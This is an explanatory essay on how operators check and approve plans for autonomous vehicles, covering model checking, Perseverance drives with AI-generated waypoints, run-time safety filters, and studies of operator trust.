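*Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) points out that testing can realistically cover only a small share of what a system might do. Formal methods, which use mathematics to check a model of the system, can cover all of the model's behaviour. The paper applies Spin, a model checker, to parts of ICAROUS, autonomy software for unmanned aircraft. NASA's Curiosity Mars rover mission also used Spin.

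Suppose the survey vehicle must never enter a closed zone and must always keep enough charge to return to the ship. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the rule is

$$\square\,(\neg\,\text{closed} \;\wedge\; b \ge r)$$

The square means "at every point in the mission", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". Here $b$ is the charge left in the battery, and $r$ is the charge needed to return from the vehicle's present position against a strong current.

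The plan in this invented example has four steps before the vehicle turns for home. The current can be weak or strong during each step, and the vehicle uses five more percentage points of charge on a step when the current is strong.

| Step | Charge used, weak or strong current | Charge left if every current is strong | Charge needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | – | 100% | 0% |
| Go to the north area | 10 or 15 | 85% | 15% |
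| Survey the north | 25 or 30 | 55% | 15% |
| Go to the south area | 10 or 15 | 40% | 20% |
| Survey the south | 20 or 25 | 15% | 20% |

With two possible currents at each of four steps, the mission can unfold in 16 ways. The model checker starts at launch, works out every state that the next step could produce, and tests the rule in each one. It can treat two runs as one when they reach the same place with the same charge, because the same events can follow. After the last survey, only five charges are possible, from 35% down to 15%.

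Fifteen of the 16 runs obey the rule. In the other, the current is strong every time, and the vehicle finishes its survey with 15% of its charge when it needs 20%. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample, a step-by-step record of how the plan can break the rule. The operator can read down the third column to find the step where the plan goes wrong.

A simulation could easily miss this. If each step independently has a one in five chance of a strong current, all four steps have one in only 0.16% of missions. There is an 85% chance that 100 random simulations would never produce that combination. The model checker finds the combination however unlikely it is, so the operator has to judge whether it is likely enough to matter.

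Now suppose she saves five points of charge by taking a shortcut from north to south. The vehicle then has enough charge in every run, but the shortcut crosses the closed zone, so the checker returns a new counterexample in which the vehicle goes to the north area, surveys it and enters the closed zone. If she keeps the original route and shortens the southern survey to save the same five points, all 16 runs pass, which proves within the model that the plan meets the requirements.

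A current stronger than the model allows could still strand the vehicle. The model also records the vehicle's position only at the end of each step, so it would not detect a leg that crosses a corner of the closed zone halfway along, unless someone added that stretch as a separate step. A vehicle that never leaves the ship would also satisfy the rule, so the operator needs a second rule requiring the vehicle to eventually survey both areas and return.

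More detail makes the model more realistic but harder to check. If the operator divides the route into 20 short legs and allows ten possible current strengths on each, the currents alone produce 10^20 possible runs. Merging identical states greatly reduces the work, but engineers usually still have to decide which details to leave out.

Model checkers can also produce plans. A standard method is to have one try to prove that the vehicle can never reach its goal, because any counterexample is a plan that reaches it. *GRAVITAS* describes a framework that uses an industrial model checker for planning and demonstrates it in a simulated survey by a REMUS-100 underwater vehicle. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu review similar methods for drones in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. A plan built this way already obeys the stated rules, so checking it again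 with the same model adds almost nothing. The operator would still need a different model or fresh evidence to find out whether the first model was wrong.

### Letting operators state the rules

Few operators write temporal logic. *An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning* (2019) describes a prototype that let people give a model checker their mission goals and constraints without learning that notation. In an experiment, people planned missions more accurately with the tool than without it, but they took longer. Their reported workload did not differ.

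This is direct evidence that a formal check can improve a mission plan when the person using it isn't a logician, but it doesn't show why. The counterexamples may have exposed errors, stating the goals explicitly may have made people think harder about them, or the extra time alone may have helped. A comparison group that spent the same time on a written checklist would separate these explanations.

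The main results concern accuracy, time and workload, so they don't show whether people's trust came to match the quality of their plans. An operator who sees "verified" on the screen might trust the whole plan, including the parts that no rule covers. The display could reduce that risk by listing the checked rules and the model's main assumptions. For example, an operator who reads "Keeps enough charge to return in currents up to one knot" instead of seeing a green tick has a reason to ask how strong the current will be.

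### Reviewing a plan with experienced eyes

A reviewer can question the rules and the model, which the software uses without checking. Someone who has worked in the area may know about the nets or remember that the chart is old. But even very experienced reviewers can't judge things that are missing from their evidence.

According to Maimone and colleagues, Perseverance's route planners expected an easy climb in the autumn of 2024 up Summerland Trail, a hill on the way out of Jezero Crater. The slope was moderate, and the ground looked like terrain that Perseverance and Curiosity had both crossed before. But it was so loose that the wheels had little grip, and many drives stopped early with faults. The planners then noticed rocks poking through on the northern side and thought it might be less slippery there. They got the rover across by driving it sideways to the slope, backwards, and sometimes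 both at once, and it eventually reached the top.

A simulator that assumed firmer ground would have produced the same error. The reviewers could change their minds after seeing the first drives fail, but the survey vehicle's operator would not have that chance, because a failed first leg could mean losing the vehicle.

Experts can also judge whether a likely problem would be dangerous or only a nuisance. In July 2025, scientists wanted Perseverance to grind a patch on a rather small rock. The engineers thought the rock would probably rotate, but after discussing the risk they decided that this would only halt the work, not damage the rover, and went ahead. The rock did move, which stopped the drill, but by then the drill had exposed enough rock for the scientists to study. In March of that year, the team had accepted the risk of grinding another rock whose surface was rougher than its guidelines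 allowed, because the scientists were very interested in it. The drill slipped too early to make a usable patch.

Both decisions make sense for a machine that stops and waits for new instructions when something goes wrong. A vehicle that does this under an ice shelf may never come back, so experience from Mars could make a reviewer too relaxed about faults in an underwater mission.

Sometimes the reviewers have good reason to relax a check. Perseverance measures its own movement by comparing successive images, and in late 2024 it crossed ground so featureless that the comparison kept failing. Two drives ended in faults. For the third, the planners turned off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. According to its design specifications, the rover can free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground had proved firm.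 The planners had replaced the old limit with one they could justify, which is much safer than raising a limit because the plan doesn't fit it.

Review also requires enough staff. The robotic operations team that does this work lost 25 members, or 53% of its staff, over the period Maimone and colleagues describe, and JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Software that drafts routes could give the remaining experts more time to check plans, but it could also produce more plans than they have time to check.

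### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres using waypoints generated by Anthropic's Claude models. The waypoints were fixed locations where the rover began following new instructions. Human planners usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. The AI-generated routes went through simulation and expert review, though neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions a formal proof.

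JPL's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Claude the data and experience they had built up over years of driving the rover. Claude then worked from slope data and overhead images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path.

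Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language originally developed for earlier Mars rovers. Anthropic reports that Claude also critiqued its own waypoints and suggested revisions. Self-critique might catch a segment that runs too close to a visible boulder, but it is much less likely to catch a hazard that the overhead images don't show, because the model is reviewing the same evidence it used to plan the route.

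The engineers ran the commands through the rover's digital twin, checking more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL describes this as a check that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes it more broadly, as a way to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. The simulation may have done both, but the difference matters because commands that are compatible with the software can still take the rover into soft sand.

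To judge how thoroughly the simulation tested the route, an outsider would need to know how many kinds of terrain the engineers tried, and neither organisation has given that figure. The number of variables isn't enough, because one simulated drive could produce hundreds of thousands of readings, such as motor currents and temperatures, while assuming the same firmness of sand throughout.

People then reviewed the plans. One stretch of the route ran through a narrow gap between sand ripples. Anthropic reports that the ripples were clearer in the rover's own pictures, which Claude had not seen. The drivers divided the route more precisely there than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor, and they probably moved the route only a short distance, but soft sand is a serious hazard for a rover. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

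The drivers could improve this part of the route because they had evidence the planner lacked. If they had looked only at the overhead images, they might have agreed with Claude because they were missing the same evidence. For the survey vehicle, a reviewer with a recent sonar scan would be more useful than one with the planner's old chart.

After the review, the team sent the commands to Mars, and Perseverance completed both drives.

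### How much people contributed to the routes

NASA JPL's announcement describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", while Anthropic reports that the mission's drivers edited it. The caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that the drivers set the first stretch of the second drive themselves, using the rover's own images of the ground ahead. The map marks "keep-in zones", the only areas in which the rover's self-driving software could choose a path.

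These accounts are consistent if JPL's phrase refers only to the waypoints Claude generated, not to the whole plan sent to Mars. They are harder to reconcile on which images Claude used. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on to place waypoints. Anthropic says human operators use images from space and from the rover, and that Claude had not seen the rover's ground-level images. Anthropic's account seems more complete because it explains why the drivers changed the route near the ripples.

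The engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will halve route-planning time. They know the work well, but this is a forecast, and it was published by Anthropic, which makes the model. Anthropic doesn't say how long the two plans took or whether the estimate includes preparing the data and reviewing the result. If the software drafts a route in minutes but the drivers spend longer checking it, the saving could be much smaller. The drivers could also meet the forecast by checking less, but that would increase the risk to the rover.

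### What two successful drives can show

The drives, a first demonstration on another planet, are good evidence that JPL could fit a language model into its planning process. Claude produced commands that the engineers could simulate and edit, and the rover carried them out safely.

The two December drives, like Autosub3's two safe returns, are very weak evidence about how often a plan would fail. Being 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 drives in a row without a failure, assuming the drives were independent and similarly difficult. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance had driven more than 45 km by October 2026. The two December drives make up about 1% of that distance.

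A safe arrival also tests more than the planner, because it depends on the waypoints, the drivers' changes and the onboard software together. The drivers had changed the route, so nobody knows how Claude's original version would have fared near the ripples. The animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that the rover's navigation software then compared possible paths from moment to moment during the drive. That software can correct for gaps in the planner's evidence. In 2023, it steered around rocks that didn't appear in the orbital images used for planning, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

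Neither organisation reports measuring operator trust. The team's approval shows that they were willing to rely on the edited and simulated plan, with the rover's hazard avoidance as a further safeguard. It doesn't show that they would have approved Claude's first draft. The edits are a good sign because they show that the drivers examined at least part of the route closely enough to disagree with it. But people probably check the first AI-planned drive on Mars more closely than they would the hundredth, especially if the earlier drives had gone well.

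JPL could learn much more by comparing routes for past drives, which would require no extra commands to Mars. Claude and a human planner could each draft routes for the same drives, and reviewers could judge them without knowing who drafted each one. Researchers would put a serious flaw in some of the routes before review, count the changes each route needed, and time the whole process, including review. Whether reviewers found the flaws would be better evidence of calibrated trust than two safely completed drives.

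No technical paper on the two drives seems to have appeared by late October 2026. Maimone and colleagues cover the period of the drives but don't mention Claude's part in them. In August, Loupia still named only the December drives and described the planning tool as something NASA was testing. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports on a paper about different software, which arrived in a late 2023 update and plans activities on board the rover. The article puts that software's gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%, but this isn't evidence for Claude's waypoints.

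## Approving a plan that the vehicle may change

Simulation, formal verification and expert review are easiest to apply when the vehicle will carry out its commands as written, but some vehicles can change the plan after launch. The survey operator might give her vehicle a list of goals and limits, then let it reorder or drop tasks, or add one if it finds something interesting. She would have to approve the mission without knowing exactly what the vehicle will do. Perseverance had a little of this freedom on its AI-planned drives, because its self-driving software chose the path within the keep-in zones.

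### From a command sequence to permitted behaviour

A fixed command sequence specifies what the vehicle will do and when. If a task runs long, the vehicle may finish late or stop, but it won't replace the task with another. When the vehicle may change the plan, the operator approves the goals, their order of priority, the changes the vehicle may make, the events that may trigger those changes, and the limits on all of these. She also relies on the onboard software that will make the choices.

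Suppose the survey vehicle has 65% of its battery left for work after the operator sets aside enough for the trip out and back. The north and south surveys each take 25% of the battery, and photographing the wreck takes 10%. The operator also lets the vehicle inspect a hydrothermal vent if it finds one in the north. Inspecting it would take 15%. There is a 20% chance of finding a vent and, independently, a 30% chance of a strong current, which would add five percentage points to every task. The operator ranks the goals north, vent, south, wreck, and after each task the vehicle picks the highest-ranked remaining goal it has enough charge for.

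| Current | Vent | Chance | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 56% | North, south, wreck |
| Weak | Yes | 14% | North, vent, south |
| Strong | No | 24% | North, south |
| Strong | Yes | 6% | North, vent, wreck |

A preview of the most likely run would show the vehicle completing all three planned tasks, but there is a 44% chance that it will do something else. In the last row, the vehicle photographs the wreck and skips the south, which she ranked above the wreck, because only the wreck still fits within the battery limit.

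Allowing the vent inspection lowers the chance of surveying the south from 100% to 94%, and the chance of photographing the wreck from 70% to 62%. If the south is essential, the operator can rank it above the vent. The vehicle will then always survey the south, and will inspect a vent only when the current is weak. She could not have learned these probabilities, or the effect of changing the ranking, from the preview.

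Real missions have many more uncertainties. If ten independent events are each 90% likely to go as expected, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

### An unexpected plume on Triton

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) studied how operators at JPL might plan this kind of mission, using a hypothetical spacecraft that makes repeated flybys of Neptune's moon Triton. Radio signals take hours to arrive, the link carries little data, and each flyby is short. A Mars lander can usually stop and wait for help when something goes wrong, but a spacecraft can't stop during a flyby.

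The researchers designed tools for describing what the team wanted and previewing what might happen. Scientists could request an observation, make it depend on an event, and rank it against others. They could also enter uncertainties, such as the chance that a camera would fail. The preview grouped simulated runs into clusters of similar outcomes and showed the most likely cluster first. Arrows showed whether adding a goal had raised or lowered the chance of achieving the others.

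Six people tried the tools over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects, and the other two were on the research team and already knew the scenario. The tools were click-through prototypes, which a facilitator operated at the participants' request.

At the start, participants learned that the spacecraft had spotted an unexpected plume on its previous flyby. Photographing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and the plume might be gone by then. The researchers guided participants towards a conditional plan, in which the spacecraft would photograph the plume only if its onboard detector found it still there.

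In the simulated flyby, the spacecraft found the plume and photographed it. But the researchers had also added a camera reset, and because of it the spacecraft could photograph only the lower-priority of the two features in the original plan. Before the flyby, the team had ranked observations believing that the highest priorities would "almost certainly happen", as the autonomy engineer put it. A high ranking can't guarantee that an observation will happen, and operators need to know which failures the forecast includes.

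### What the operators asked for

Some scientists wanted the detailed forecast earlier. A rough estimate had first suggested that the spacecraft couldn't make all three observations they wanted. The detailed forecast, based on 10,000 simulated outcomes, later showed a 2% chance of making all three. One scientist worried that a real team could spend a month arguing over which to give up before learning that all three were possible. A 2% chance is too small to rely on, but the team could try to increase it.

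Participants found it useful to switch between the summary and individual runs. The summary helped them find runs that came close to a power or time limit, and the details of those runs showed how that happened. They mostly used timelines and paid less attention to the diagram of how tasks depended on each other, though the plan was simple enough that they may not have needed it.

The forecasts also changed how the scientists negotiated. When one scientist made room for the plume, the chance of getting their own observation fell from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt this compromised the observation, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. Some scientists also found the probabilities rather arbitrary because the models described parts of the solar system that people know little about, which seems a good reason for caution. In the survey example, raising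 the assumed chance of finding a vent from 20% to 50% would raise the chance of skipping the south from 6% to 15%.

Castano and colleagues set out to learn whether operators would trust and accept a plan with no single predicted outcome, but they report no measure of trust. The discussions suggest that people may resist such a plan when it puts their own goals at risk or when they doubt the probabilities, but they don't show whether the tools made anyone's trust better calibrated. The researchers conclude that the tools suit autonomous missions, a strong claim to base on six people using mock-ups in one scenario.

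Deciding whether to trust the spacecraft next time would also be difficult. If it reports no plume, the plume may have gone or the detector may have missed it. Suppose half of 100 sites have plumes, and the detector misses one plume in five but never raises a false alarm. It would report no plume at 60 sites and be wrong about ten of them. The spacecraft can't send back every image for people to check, so Castano and colleagues propose software that estimates how likely each explanation is.

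### How rover teams work out what they want

A planner can rank goals only if someone has decided their relative importance. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who helped operate the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. They wanted to know how teams form their planning intent, meaning what they want the rover to achieve and what they would give up for it.

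Mars rover scientists start with goals for the next two or three months, then outline the next three to five Martian days. They settle the exact activities only in the last planning round, when they have the rover's latest data. A scientist may ask for a picture of a rock from a certain angle. Engineers run simulations to find out which requests are feasible, and the team negotiates a plan that engineers can turn into commands.

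Much of this depends on people who can explain one group's needs to another. They clarify requests that seem to conflict, describe the trade-offs of each option, and propose compromises. The missions created some of these jobs months after operations began, once the need for better coordination became clear. About 40% of the remarks the researchers sorted were about connecting science and engineering. However, seven of the ten interviewees had coordination roles, so the choice of interviewees may partly explain that share.

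Scientists often didn't know exactly what they wanted at the start, and worked it out by comparing possible plans and talking to colleagues as new data arrived. Chan and colleagues therefore question the common assumption in automated planning research that people can state their intent perfectly in advance. For example, the survey operator's first ranking, which puts the vent above the south, may seem sensible until she learns that the vehicle could then skip the south altogether.

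This makes repeated previews valuable, but a vehicle that can't contact its operators must still act on whatever intent they had worked out by launch. A team could prepare by asking what the vehicle should do in the hardest cases, such as when it can complete only one of two important goals.

Chan and colleagues expect operators to trust a system more if it analyses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes account of the wider mission. This is plausible, but they inferred it from interviews about how people work together and did not measure trust in a planner. One interviewee said that the purpose of planning was to give everyone a voice, so that they would be happy with the result. Giving everyone a voice may well make a team more willing to approve a plan, even if the plan is bad.

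### Limits that stay in force during the mission

The operator doesn't have to predict every run if she can rely on the vehicle to stay within certain limits whatever it decides to do. This is the idea behind bounded autonomy, in which people give a machine freedom to pursue its goals but restrict how it may do so.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme that developed software for a satellite that inspects another by flying around it. A neural network controls the satellite. The laboratory trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards over many simulated attempts.

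In the interface design, the operator enters preferences, such as saving time or fuel. The display then shows several courses of action, each from a different algorithm, and the satellite's probable path for each. She can choose one or substitute her own plan. In another window, she can turn limits on or off, drag them into priority order, and set their values. The limits include a minimum distance from other satellites, a minimum battery charge, and a ban on pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun.

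A run-time assurance layer, which works like a filter, enforces these limits during the mission. It checks each command from the neural network and passes on those that are safe. One version corrects an unsafe command by looking for the closest safe one:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety conditions}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the network wants and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the satellite receives. If $h$ is the margin before the satellite breaks a limit, a simple safety condition is

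$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot{h}$ is how fast the margin is changing and $\alpha$ is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is nearly gone.

Suppose the survey vehicle must stay at least 5 metres above the seabed, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second. At a height of 25 metres, the margin is 20 metres, so the vehicle may descend at up to 2 metres per second. At 15 metres the maximum is 1 metre per second, and at 7 metres it is 0.2. If the controller commands a constant descent of 1.5 metres per second, the filter allows this at 25 metres but slows the vehicle at the two lower heights. This example assumes that the vehicle can change its vertical speed instantly.

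Unlike a hard constraint in a planner, this filter responds to the vehicle's measured position, so it can help when a current pushes the vehicle off the route. It can do this only if the measurements are right and the thrusters are strong enough. If the altimeter reads 3 metres too high, the filter will let the vehicle descend to 2 metres above the seabed.

For limits that don't fit this method, such as total fuel use, the STARS team used a filter that switches to a backup controller. The ranking also needs care, because limits can conflict. A satellite might have to turn towards the Sun to charge its battery while keeping a sensor pointed away from the Sun. Before approving the mission, the operator should know which limits the software may relax and which it must always obey.

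A satellite may have a good safety record only because the filter keeps correcting its controller. In the programme's training experiments, neural networks could come to depend on the filter's corrections unless the training penalised them for each one. An operator who sees only that the satellite broke no limits could miss this. The STARS interface design includes a timeline of when the filter intervened and why, which would help her tell whether the controller stays within limits on its own or relies on the filter.

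### What the STARS team tested

The technical parts of STARS are further along than the evidence about its operators.

| Part of the programme | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Neural-network controllers | Trained them in simulation and tried them on drones standing in for satellites |
| Run-time filter | Tested it in the drone laboratory and on spacecraft processors |
| Changing controllers and limits | Connected the interface to the laboratory, where changes took effect in real time |
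| Settings window, help cards and timeline | Published mock-ups |
| Adjusting the weights on goals during a mission | Left this out of the interface because the method was not mature enough |
| Effect on operators' awareness and trust | Planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators |

In the drone laboratory, the controller stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. On the processors, the networks and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds to run, fast enough to control an inspection. These results don't show whether an operator would choose sensible limits or notice when a controller was working outside the conditions it was trained on.

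STARS also assumes that someone supervises the satellite and can override it with scripted commands. The survey operator would have to set her limits before launch and couldn't change them afterward. The ability to turn limits off is therefore more worrying for her, because she couldn't restore one if she found she needed it.

### Trust gained by watching earlier runs

Operators might also come to trust a vehicle by watching it work without help. Robinson, Williams and colleagues studied this in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), using robots built for an underground search competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They analysed four earlier cave missions, then ran 12 half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane. Three or four ground robots searched for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor.

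Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 hours' experience of such missions. On each course, they first ran a mission in which they could direct the robots, then watched one in which they could not, though they still checked what the robots reported finding. Safety staff followed the robots and could stop them in an emergency.

| Matched missions | Found when the operator could direct the robots | Found by the robots alone |
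|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

The mission records add up to 90 objects with an operator's help and 79 without. Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they included two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out. The safety staff had to stop robots in both conditions, but too rarely for a useful comparison.

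In interviews after the runs, the operators said that watching the robots had increased their trust and made them less inclined to intervene. One said the robots were more capable than he had thought. The interviews also covered an earlier cave run, in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over and caused them to roll and damage their hardware. These experiences gave both operators good reasons to interfere less, though they still couldn't always understand why the robots made certain choices. The researchers did not measure trust on a scale or test whether it matched the robots' reliability.

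A good run can give little warning of a bad one, as the two unaided missions on course 2 show. In one, the robots found 14 objects, and the operator called their performance very impressive. In the other, they failed to get past a narrow gap and found only seven.

A plan that the vehicle may change is harder to approve when conditions are new. One operator said he should approach a new course by trusting the autonomy before trying to take over. The other said the robots sometimes got stuck outdoors because their exploration software handled large open areas poorly, and that he wouldn't know enough about some environments to protect a robot there. The second operator's caution seems wiser for a vehicle that nobody can reach, since success in tunnels is weak evidence of how the robots will handle open ground.

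One operator suggested that newcomers should watch autonomous runs during training. A good test would have some trainees watch runs on familiar courses, then ask all trainees to predict how well the robots would do on a new course and where they would get stuck. If the trainees who watched made more optimistic predictions than the others but no more accurate ones, watching would have raised their trust without calibrating it.

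### The US Navy's MQ-20 demonstration

On 10 September 2026, the US Navy tested a way to connect its usual mission planning to an autonomous aircraft. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics, stood in for a future autonomous aircraft. The planners set the aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations, and software called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) converted these into a form the aircraft could use. The test ran from preparing the plan to reviewing the results.

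The flight was part of an exercise at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. The demonstration was run from the manufacturer's site near Palmdale, according to the company's press release, which Seapower published as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026).

*Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that personnel gave the aircraft a plan of what to do and when, then watched it carry out the plan. The phrase "authorities and limitations" sounds more like approval of a range of permitted behaviour, but neither account describes the aircraft reordering, dropping or adding a task. The flight is therefore better evidence that the Navy can pass a plan to an autonomous aircraft than that its planners can foresee what the aircraft might change.

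An earlier Navy test, in December 2025, gave aircraft more freedom to respond to events. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes two autonomous target drones that defended patrol areas against simulated enemy aircraft. A simulated fighter led the mission and assigned the drones their tasks.

The programme manager said that CAMP can reduce the burden on operators, but neither Ryan nor Ceder reports a measurement of workload or trust. The Navy could study trust by showing planners several translated missions before flight, including one in which the software had dropped a limit, and recording which missions they approved.
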